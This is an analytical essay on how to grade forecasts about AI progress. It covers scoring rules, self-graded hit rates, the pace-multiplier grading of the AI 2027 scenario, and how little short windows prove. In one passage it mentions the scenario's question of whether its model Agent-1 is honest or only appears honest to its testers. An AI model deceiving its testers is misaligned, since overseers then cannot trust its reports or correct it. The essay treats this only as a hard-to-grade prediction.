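Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, also applies to ranges. An 80 per cent range should contain the true value four times in five. In the AI Digest survey, only 57.7 per cent of the 111 revenue ranges contained the true value. Across all seven numerical questions, about 77 per cent of 906 ranges did, which looks close to ideal, but those ranges depend on only seven outcomes. If OpenAI had grown more slowly in 2025, dozens of the wrong revenue ranges would have been right all at once.

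Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If labs launch a new flagship in 30 per cent of months, someone who says 30 per cent every month is perfectly calibrated but can't say which months will have a launch. A forecaster who says 80 per cent before some months and 10 per cent before the others gets a better Brier score if launches then happen at those rates.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and states *p*, the expected penalty is

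*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²*

which is lowest when *p = q*. A rule that used the plain gap instead of its square would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believed an event was 60 per cent likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so, but only 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but it penalises misplaced confidence far more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the average of −ln(*x*), where *x* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the three OpenAI questions it is 0.715, again slightly worse than the 0.693 for always saying 50 per cent. The two scores differ most on rare events. If a serious break-in happens, the Brier penalty is 0.980 for a forecaster who gave it 1 per cent and 0.998 for one who gave it 0.1 per cent. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the penalty for saying 0 per cent is infinite.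 This makes the logarithmic score better suited to safety incidents, where the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 could decide which precautions a lab takes. However, one bad forecast or mistaken resolution can ruin a forecaster's average score.

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. Always forecasting 50 per cent is a sensible baseline only if nobody knows how often such events happen. Suppose at least one lab reports a break-in in 95 per cent of quarters. Always forecasting 95 per cent would then average 0.0475, so a forecaster who scores 0.06 has done better than the 50 per cent baseline but no better than the base rate.

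A natural baseline for revenue forecasts is that the previous year's growth will continue. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1 times in 2024. Applying that rate to the survey's outdated figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.6 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion also badly underestimated revenue, but it was slightly closer to the outcome than the trend was.

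Predictions can be useful for testing a claim even if they reveal almost nothing about the forecaster's skill. The results of the 2027 predictions about releases, break-ins and cloud sales could change someone's view of the competition claim. But these predictions all have probabilities between 44 and 52 per cent, because their thresholds fall between what two rival explanations imply, so each will get a Brier score between about 0.19 and 0.31 whether or not it comes true.

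### The State of AI Report's hit rate

Many public forecasts have no probabilities, so one can only count how many came true. State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions, published from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits earn half credit. How partial hits are counted matters most for the latest batch, whose two hits, five partial hits and three misses score either 20 or 45 per cent.

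The editors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can check the verdicts. Some look generous. In 2021 the report predicted that a small type of image-recognition model would match the best accuracy on a standard test, 90.88 per cent, with a tenth of the parameters. According to State of AI Report, the model it cited as proof reached 89.53 per cent with 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the leader's 2.44 billion. The editors recorded a hit, although the model missed both conditions. By their own definition, a prediction earns a partial when a model approaches the threshold but does not cross it. Correcting this verdict would lower the strict hit rate to 46 per cent.

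A larger problem is that a hit rate rewards safe predictions. A forecaster could keep a perfect record by predicting every year that Nvidia would still sell the most AI chips. In 2019 the report predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million, about a tenth of the threshold, so the prediction was not a serious test. It still counted as much as the prediction that DeepMind would master the computer game StarCraft.

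The State of AI Report acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", and argues that most of its predictions are of unlikely events. That may be true, but without probabilities stated in advance, nobody can tell how good its record is. Of its 69 predictions, 33 came true. If their average chance was 30 per cent, about 21 should have come true, and 33 would be an excellent result. If the average chance was 70 per cent, about 48 should have come true, and 33 would be poor.

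Similar caution applies to the report's July 2026 conclusion that it predicted technology and the companies building it better than it predicted dealmakers and governments. Seven of its ten predictions about industry were hits, compared with two of eight about geopolitics and investment combined. If the two groups were equally easy to predict, a gap at least that large in favour of industry would still appear about 8 per cent of the time, and the industry predictions may also have been safer.

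### Predictions in pairs

One remedy is to publish an easier and a harder prediction on each subject, with a probability for both. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, did this in "AI predictions for 2026", which she published in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas she named a task that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, at about 80 per cent, and another that it probably wouldn't, at about 20 per cent. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her assessment of all ten as of 13 August:

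| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
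| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Forecasters gain less from safe predictions under this method, because someone who labels near-certainties "80 per cent" will be right more than 80 per cent of the time. The pairs also show whether Cotra expected too much of AI, in which case several of the easier tasks would remain undone at the end of the year, or too little, in which case several of the harder ones would be done. If her probabilities are right and the tasks are independent, there is only a 6 per cent chance that three or more of the harder tasks will be done.

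The tasks are unlikely to be fully independent, because faster general progress would help with all of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. A similar error could affect both halves of every pair.

Some of these predictions are also hard to resolve. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. She thought the prediction had been "beaten in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. If all five easier tasks are done by the end of the year and the other four harder ones aren't, her Brier score will be 0.10 with the mathematics paper counted as done and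 0.04 otherwise. For the *Slay the Spire 2* prediction, the August post compares the AI with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, but the January post doesn't include that limit.

Cotra delegated much of the judging to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They disagreed about the birthday party: Fable's verdict was that an AI had probably already organised one without anyone reporting it, and Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. AI judges make it quick to check many forecasts, but these two were assessing what they and their competitors could do, so it was sensible for a human to decide the close cases.

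She forecast revenue in a similar way. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion. She gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance that it would be more than $300 billion. You and Bye put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, although Anthropic counts cloud sales gross and OpenAI counts them net. Anthropic alone reached about $81 billion at the end of October. Unless revenue falls sharply, the total will end the year above her median, but it could still be well inside her range.

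Pairs would also improve the prediction that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will make at least 19 releases in 2027. With the same two possible rates, 15 and 22.5 a year, there is an 81 per cent chance of at least 14 releases and a 21 per cent chance of at least 24. A forecaster who initially gives the faster rate a 50 per cent chance should lower that to 6 per cent after fewer than 14 releases or 28 per cent after 14 to 18, and raise it to 71 per cent after 19 to 23 or 95 per cent after 24 or more. With the single threshold of 19, the forecaster could move only to 20 or 82 per cent, and would treat 19 releases the same as 30.

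## Grading a whole scenario against events

A scenario such as *AI 2027* puts dozens of dated predictions on a single timeline. Marking each one right or wrong would hide cases where events happen in the predicted order but late. The *AI 2027* self-assessment therefore measures how fast real events are moving along the path the scenario described.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say their goal in *AI 2027* (2025) was "predictive accuracy". In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore expected events to run slower than the scenario, so a slightly slower pace would not contradict what they believed in April 2025.

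### The pace multiplier

The February 2026 grading by AI Futures Project sets out the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, dated trajectory.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the trajectory and, if they are, estimate their speed.
4. Move the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match.

The third step produces a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real events divided by the speed the scenario predicted. For a milestone that events have already reached,

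*pace multiplier = time from publication to the scenario's date / time from publication to the real date*

A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, stood at $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or 0.33. Over such a short period, the choice of days within each month changes the result. Counting from 3 April to 30 June and to 1 October gives 0.49, while counting to 1 June and to 31 October gives 0.28. Lifland later gave the authors' own figure as 44 per cent.

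A private company's official valuation changes only when investors buy shares, so it can stay the same for months and then jump. By spring 2026, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend with the scenario, in which the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April. He based this on secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares. OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion. If Lifland was right, the multiplier for this measure had risen from 0.44 to about 1 within months, so valuation alone is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress.

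The fourth step uses the multiplier to calculate new dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, and the end of that year is 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, those 33 months become about 51, so the process ends in mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the pace so far will also apply to events that have not begun.

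### The grading of February 2026

The first grading covered predictions up to the end of 2025 and put quantitative progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 per cent. For the individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84.

The averages differ because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven had multipliers averaging 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to give an overall mean of 0.75. Averaging by category stops one well-covered subject from dominating the result. The authors prefer this method because they are mainly uncertain about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly.

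That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but a reader who thinks chips determine how fast everything else moves could fairly prefer 75 per cent. The computing grades are also among the least certain. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they admitted "extremely wide uncertainty". Kaplan later said that outsiders had overestimated the computing power behind Claude models, which is another reason for caution.

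| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two versions of the predicted path | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
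| Software research uplift (how much AI speeds up that research) | Rising to 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | About 17% of the predicted pace |

OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion against $18 billion. A pace multiplier compares times rather than amounts, so it depends on how fast revenue grows in the scenario. There, the leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026. If that means the end of 2026, revenue in the scenario grows by about 10 per cent a month and reaches $20 billion about one month after $18 billion. OpenAI therefore covered roughly ten months of the scenario in nine, a multiplier of about 1.1.

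Among the benchmarks, the forecast was least accurate for the test of software faults, where the score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast too high, predicting 88 per cent for the end of 2025, when the best score was 81.

The coding-task result shows how much a grade can depend on which version of a forecast is used. The authors had published a graph whose predicted path contained an error. They reported that progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of that path and 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model they had meant to plot. A strict judge would use the published graph, since that was the forecast readers saw. The corrected path is more useful for estimating when later milestones will arrive.

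### The regrading of August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace of progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's, depending on the measures included and the method of averaging. They had also changed the measures. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these were old, and left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's fictional leading Chinese lab, because they had too little data. They also split software research uplift in two, because the scenario gives separate figures for publicly available AI and the leading lab's internal AI. In February they had compared a single estimate with both figures.

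Changes like these can raise a grade even if nothing happens in the world. Suppose four measures have multipliers of 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.73. Dropping the first raises the average to 0.9. The removed predictions included the worst benchmark miss but also computing predictions that had been mostly on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Removing expired predictions makes sense in a measure of current speed, but showing how much AI had actually accelerated since February would also have required regrading the measures common to both dates.

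In the August grading, the largest error was in public attention to AI. The authors' chosen survey showed no progress, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. One reader trusted the survey more, arguing that people who write about AI mostly meet others who care about it, and that much of the public had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face or had dismissed it as hype. The authors' side conceded that outsiders with no other evidence should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

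A better reason to treat the result separately, raised in the same discussion, is that public inattention doesn't slow AI progress. Public attention can therefore count against the scenario as a description of the world while being only weak evidence of how soon its technical milestones will arrive. The authors thought they perhaps should have excluded it from a measure of pace. That argument would have been just as sound in April 2025, although excluding the measure after a bad result would look convenient.

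The regrading also includes a clear miss on a qualitative prediction. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power. The authors thought they would probably have heard by August if this had happened. Their estimate that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by about six months was more accurate, since one composite index put the gap at about four months.

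### When the authors grade themselves

Authors who grade their own work can choose the categories, the averaging method and which predictions to drop, and each choice can favour them even if they are honest. AI Futures Project's best defence is that it published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result, along with averages it considered misleading, two of which were higher than its headline figure. Outsiders can redo the calculations, which isn't possible with most forecasts about AI.

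Outside gradings aren't automatically stricter than forecasters' own. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged in autumn 2025 that events had "substantially vindicated" the scenario's mid-2025 predictions and were only about a month behind. The scenario was then just six months old, so if events due by the end of August arrived by the end of September, the multiplier was 150 days over 180, or 0.83. A reader objected that test scores were still a few points below the predicted level and might not reach it until October or November. He also pointed out that forecasting August from April is not especially difficult.

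An independent tracker, run by a man in Hamburg who works on companies' use of AI, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In spring 2026 he classified 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Of the 53 predictions, 27 (51 per cent) were on schedule or better, but 22 had no firm verdict, so 51 per cent is not a hit rate. Of the 31 with a firm verdict, 87 per cent were on schedule or better. The true success rate could be well below 87 per cent if the "emerging" cases turn out badly. The tracker also marks a prediction as "behind" whether it is a week late or two years late.

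He found that capabilities tended to arrive later than the scenario predicted, while risks tended to appear earlier. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027. Anthropic's security testers reported about a year before that, in spring 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws without human help. A single multiplier would average this lead with the delays elsewhere, so neither would be visible.

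The tracker is not fully independent of AI Futures Project's gradings. Its author uses them to calibrate some of his own, which partly explains any agreement between the two. AI agents collect his evidence each week, and he approves every change of status. He started the project after friends dismissed the scenario, because he wanted a record to show them. That gives him some reason to grade generously, although he publishes the evidence for and against each prediction.

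### Whether one speed fits every trend

In spring 2026 a critic of the scenario argued that the headline figure of 65 per cent mixed important trends with unimportant ones. He thought the scenario depended above all on AI speeding up its own development, which the authors had put at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. Much of the rest of the figure came from benchmarks and data centres, which had little direct connection to what AI could do in the real world.

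Kokotajlo replied that revenue measures real usefulness fairly directly, and that it had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, already more than the scenario's $55 billion for 2026. Part of this lead comes from Anthropic counting cloud sales gross. The critic accepted that revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but found it low for systems with such high test scores. He thought the gap showed how hard it is for businesses to put AI to work.

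Kokotajlo and Lifland also argued that the 17 per cent was misleading. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their revised estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its beginning. AI's contribution had grown during the year, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

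Suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.5 times a year later. New evidence then shows that the true starting figure was 1.1, and it rises to 1.3 over the year. Because the figure has only just reached the scenario's starting level, that comparison gives a pace multiplier of zero, even though the figure rose by 0.2, exactly as predicted. If it keeps rising at that rate, each later milestone will arrive one year late, so a milestone two years into the scenario would take three years. A forecaster who instead assumed progress at 17 per cent of the scenario's pace would expect it to take nearly twelve.

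The critic added corrections to his article, but his broader point stands, because a grade that combines a fixed delay with a slower rate can't give reliable dates for later events. Graders could avoid this by reporting the starting error and the growth rate separately, as with the AI Digest survey's outdated revenue figure.

Another reader of the exchange objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027, and in the second, automated research then causes a sudden leap. The first could come true on schedule without the second. Lifland expected some evidence about the leap to appear beforehand, though he thought it would need careful interpretation.

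Some of that evidence arrived in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. By that measure, 24 months of the scenario had taken 19 months in reality, about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. The February grading had found the slowest progress in this same area.

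The first grade concerned software research and the second concerned the overall pace of AI progress, so the jump from 0.17 to 1.26 exaggerates the change. The new figure also depends on one company and on METR's wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's 80 per cent share applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, the central estimate is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the range is 1.2 to 2.4. The lower end could remove most or all of the five-month lead.

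### Generous readings of the story

Most of *AI 2027* is prose, which leaves more room for generous interpretation. In February, its authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The story describes coding agents that take instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The authors saw no especially large use of Slack but found the prediction correct in spirit, because people did let agents work more independently. They were stricter about a passage on training models to follow written principles, noting that it was already true when they published it. They left open the dispute over Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, where the text could also support either verdict.

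Readers challenged several of the grades. Bioweapon capabilities had been graded as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to higher risk levels. One reader replied that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and that the relevant studies mostly measured how much the models helped novices. A precautionary change of level is evidence of growing capability, but it doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon.

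Another reader asked how passages about Agent-1, the scenario's first major research model, could be mostly correct. According to the scenario's own graph, Agent-1 should have been able to complete coding tasks lasting between a week and a month, and no known model could. A passage can be right about how people use AI and wrong about how capable it is, so it needs more than one grade.

Descriptions of a model's goals are even harder to grade, such as the passages on whether Agent-1 is honest or only appears so to its testers. The story doesn't settle which is true, so hardly any observation from 2025 could have contradicted it. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post observed that nobody can grade a statement that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

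In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the authors judged the real gap between the top American labs to be at most two months. In the model by Choi and colleagues, closely matched firms are more likely to deploy early, so the scenario may have understated the competitive pressure to do so. A pace multiplier can't show whether that pressure had any effect, since better chips could also keep milestones on time.

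A reader also asked which company the authors thought was in front, since different labs led in different areas. Even this miss is hard to state exactly without a named leader and a fixed measure.

### Two gradings of *Situational Awareness*

*Situational Awareness* has no month-by-month story, so its graders have judged its claims one at a time. A grading from March 2026 scored each of its themes numerically. A second, from June 2026, covered eight predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

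The March and June graders disagreed about Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake. The March grader chose revenue. That grader took him to have predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and found at most $60 billion. Readers objected that this was within a factor of two with months left, and the grader agreed that the score seemed harsh. The June grader gave only one verdict of "wrong", to the prediction that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had free models three to six months behind the leaders, at a fraction of the price. The June grader thought revenue was behind too, but did not include it among his eight verdicts.

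The verdict on free models depends on how broadly one reads the prediction. On a narrow reading, the prediction was only that the very best models would remain secret, which was still true. The June grader chose the broader reading, which he thought a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the labs' secrets depends on rivals staying well behind. When a reader objected that investors were still paying for a lead, he admitted that the margin was not huge. He had also said he would reopen the question if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

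Both graders did much of their research with Claude, and the June grader drew on the March grading, so where they agree, the June verdict adds little to the March one. Both the June verdict that computing power and algorithms were improving on schedule and the March discussion also cite an audit from June 2025, which found individual models scattered by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three, around the predicted line. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and algorithms together to add one order of magnitude a year, so a single model could be six months early or late and still seem to fit.

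### Whose $100 billion?

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was narrower than either grading implies. He asked when a big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would earn $100 billion a year from AI products and API access. He estimated mid-2026 by assuming that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $10 billion in early 2025 and double every six months, an extrapolation he called very naive. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so the exact answer is closer to September 2026.

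| Whose revenue | Annualized figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud business, AI only | Over $15 billion | First quarter of 2026 |
| Google Cloud, including services other than AI | Over $80 billion | First quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Over $40 billion | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | End of July 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $105 billion | August 2026 |
| All generative AI, with double counting removed | About $175 billion | June 2026 |

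The first two figures come from *The 2026 Artificial Intelligence Industrialization*, a finance newsletter, and the rest from You and Bye. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cites a similar Bloomberg figure for OpenAI.

The forecast appears to have failed on Aschenbrenner's own terms. Google Cloud's total revenue in the first quarter was running at less than $100 billion a year, and only part of that came from AI. Google also earns money from AI outside its cloud business, so the verdict could depend on whether advertising beside AI-written search answers counts as revenue from an AI product. Settling the question would also require checking Microsoft and Meta in the same way.

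The two graders looked at AI labs instead, and used figures that were soon out of date. The June grader relied on reports from the spring and put Anthropic's revenue at $19 billion to $20 billion a year, but the second-quarter revenue in the company's share filing was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Anthropic was growing so fast that a figure a few months old could be less than half the current one.

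If the forecast had been about OpenAI and Anthropic together, it would have been nearly right. You and Bye estimate that the two labs' combined annualized revenue was about $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion some four months later, though they warn that the dates and amounts are uncertain. Assuming steady growth between those points, it would have been about $89 billion at the end of June. The forecast would still be wrong under a strict deadline. Its pace multiplier would be about 0.92, since the two labs took 26 months from the essay's publication to pass a mark that Aschenbrenner's trend reached in 24. If the forecast had been about the whole industry, it would have been too low.

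## Judging long-term predictions after a short time

In March 2026, a grader marked down Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast months before it fell due. Many claims about labs cover several years, but people want to know much sooner whether they are proving correct. That is hard to tell when the evaluation window, the time between making a prediction and judging it, is short. Waiting is also a problem, because a believer can always defend a failing claim by asking for more time.

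### How long it takes to detect a change of pace

Suppose a lab has been releasing four models a year and competition raises its true rate to six. An outsider who counts its releases can make two mistakes: seeing a speed-up that isn't there, or missing one that is. A common standard allows a 5 per cent chance of the first mistake and a 20 per cent chance of the second. The chance of detecting a real change, here 80 per cent, is called the test's power. Under the Poisson model, the number of years needed is approximately

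*T = ((1.645 √λ₀ + 0.842 √λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀))²*

where λ₀ is the old rate, λ₁ is the new one, and the two constants come from the normal curve. For rates of four and six, the answer is about seven years. If competition doubled the rate to eight, about two years would be enough.

After a single year, the outsider would need to count at least nine releases to find a speed-up, because a lab that still averages four will reach eight slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. A lab that now averages six makes nine or more in only 15 per cent of years. Failing to find a speed-up is therefore 85 per cent likely if the lab has sped up and 98 per cent likely if it hasn't. That result should lower belief in the speed-up only from 50 to 46 per cent.

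Counting three labs together would cut the seven years to about two and a half, if each lab independently sped up by 50 per cent. The prediction of at least 19 releases in 2027 can be tested in one year only because the test allows an 18 per cent chance of a false alarm. The result would be enough to change a forecaster's confidence, but not to establish that releases had sped up.

A seven-year count is also hard to do in this industry. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody has seven years of its releases to count. Chips, training methods and the labs' products would all change in that time, so the outsider could not attribute a difference in the rate to competition.

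### How little silence proves

Serious accidents are rarer than releases, so a forecaster often has to judge a claim about them from a period in which none has happened. Suppose one person thinks competition creates an 80 per cent chance of an AI accident costing over $1 billion within five years, and another puts the chance at 20 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, a year without an accident has a probability of 72 per cent on the first view and 96 per cent on the second. After one such year, someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should lower the probability of the first only to 43 per cent.

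The change is even smaller if most of the risk comes in later years, for instance because models become more capable. The last column below keeps the same five-year totals but assumes that the underlying risk doubles every year.

| Years without an accident | Belief in the first view, constant risk | Belief in the first view, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% |
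| 4 | 25% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

An accident in the first year would change belief far more than a year without one. If the risk is constant, an accident would raise belief in the first view from 50 to 86 per cent. If labs disclose incidents late, a year with no reported accident is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because an accident may have happened but not yet been disclosed.

### Errors that a short window invites

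People tend to ask whether a trend has changed just after a striking result. After results for Claude Mythos Preview came out, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model might represent six months of progress in two, based on a result on METR's coding tasks that he inferred from its score on another index. The model before it, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly above the trend for the length of task it completed half the time, and on the trend or slightly below it for the length it completed 80 per cent of the time.

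The choice of window can create a trend by itself. A lab that averages four releases a year has only a 2 per cent chance of making four or more in a quarter chosen in advance. Over three years, the chance of at least one such quarter rises to about 21 per cent, and a commentator who writes only after a busy quarter will always have one to cite. A lull misleads in the same way. Someone judging Google's flagship line on 3 September 2026 would have found a missed launch, but by late November the company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

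A single event can also dominate a short record. The acceleration that Epoch AI traced to reasoning models was real, but it came from one invention, so it is weak evidence of how often labs will make another. Similarly, if we compared the damage from AI incidents in two half-years, the difference would mostly depend on which one included the attack on Hugging Face.

Some forecasts are right about what will happen but wrong about when. Todd found that, over 18 months, people would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. A judge who checked after six months would have marked wrong many forecasts that came true within the following year. The leaders still deserve a worse grade than someone who named the right date, because a government that prepares a year too early uses up money and political support it may need later. Grading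 the event and its date separately would show both that the leaders predicted the event and that they got the date wrong.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a 1988 study by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated the same decision to operate, with the same odds, more highly when they read that the patient had survived. If an AI lab's launch without proper testing has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, about 98 out of 100 such launches will look like good decisions.

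METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An autumn without incidents could not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the evidence showed in July. Bad outcomes can also mislead. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert looks worse because of the break-in that followed, but a fair judgment would also consider how many earlier alerts had been false.

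Journalists sometimes report a forecast as failed before it falls due. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the *AI 2027* authors' later dates as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticises several newspapers for comparing the authors' old most likely year for AGI with their new median, the date by which they see a 50 per cent chance of it arriving. The two can differ by years within a single forecast. If someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2029.

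### How the *AI 2027* authors moved their dates

The authors have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
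| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Most of the change in the forecast dates during 2025 came from the authors' own reasoning. Lifland moved his date in July after correcting errors in their forecasting model and after METR's trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. At the end of the year, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Its authors wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Kokotajlo also thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario, but the later dates did not measure how much the labs had slowed.

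In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models, including Opus 4.6, had continued a fast trend in the length of coding task that AI could complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The new results were real evidence, but much of it covered only three to five months, or about one doubling. METR had also released a new version of its test, which showed a faster trend than the old one.

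Kokotajlo changed his forecast in April partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take about three years before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but he lowered this to one year. The reduction removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or six months at his new rate. His median for automated coding moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so this judgement may account for a third of the change.

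The August update added little new evidence. On 16 August, AI Futures Project published more methods for forecasting when coding will be automated, based on lab revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo found it striking that these gave almost the same date as the old method. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have unintentionally favoured its existing views. It also began making its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

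On 10 November the group published a post claiming in its title that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland and colleagues now expected a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a lab's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Neither Lifland's nor Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been as early as 2027 in April 2025, although the title suggests a return to their original view.

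The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the authors inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, their model had given that speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance of arriving by November. The result also went against their December 2025 update, which had moved their dates later because they lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all of it.

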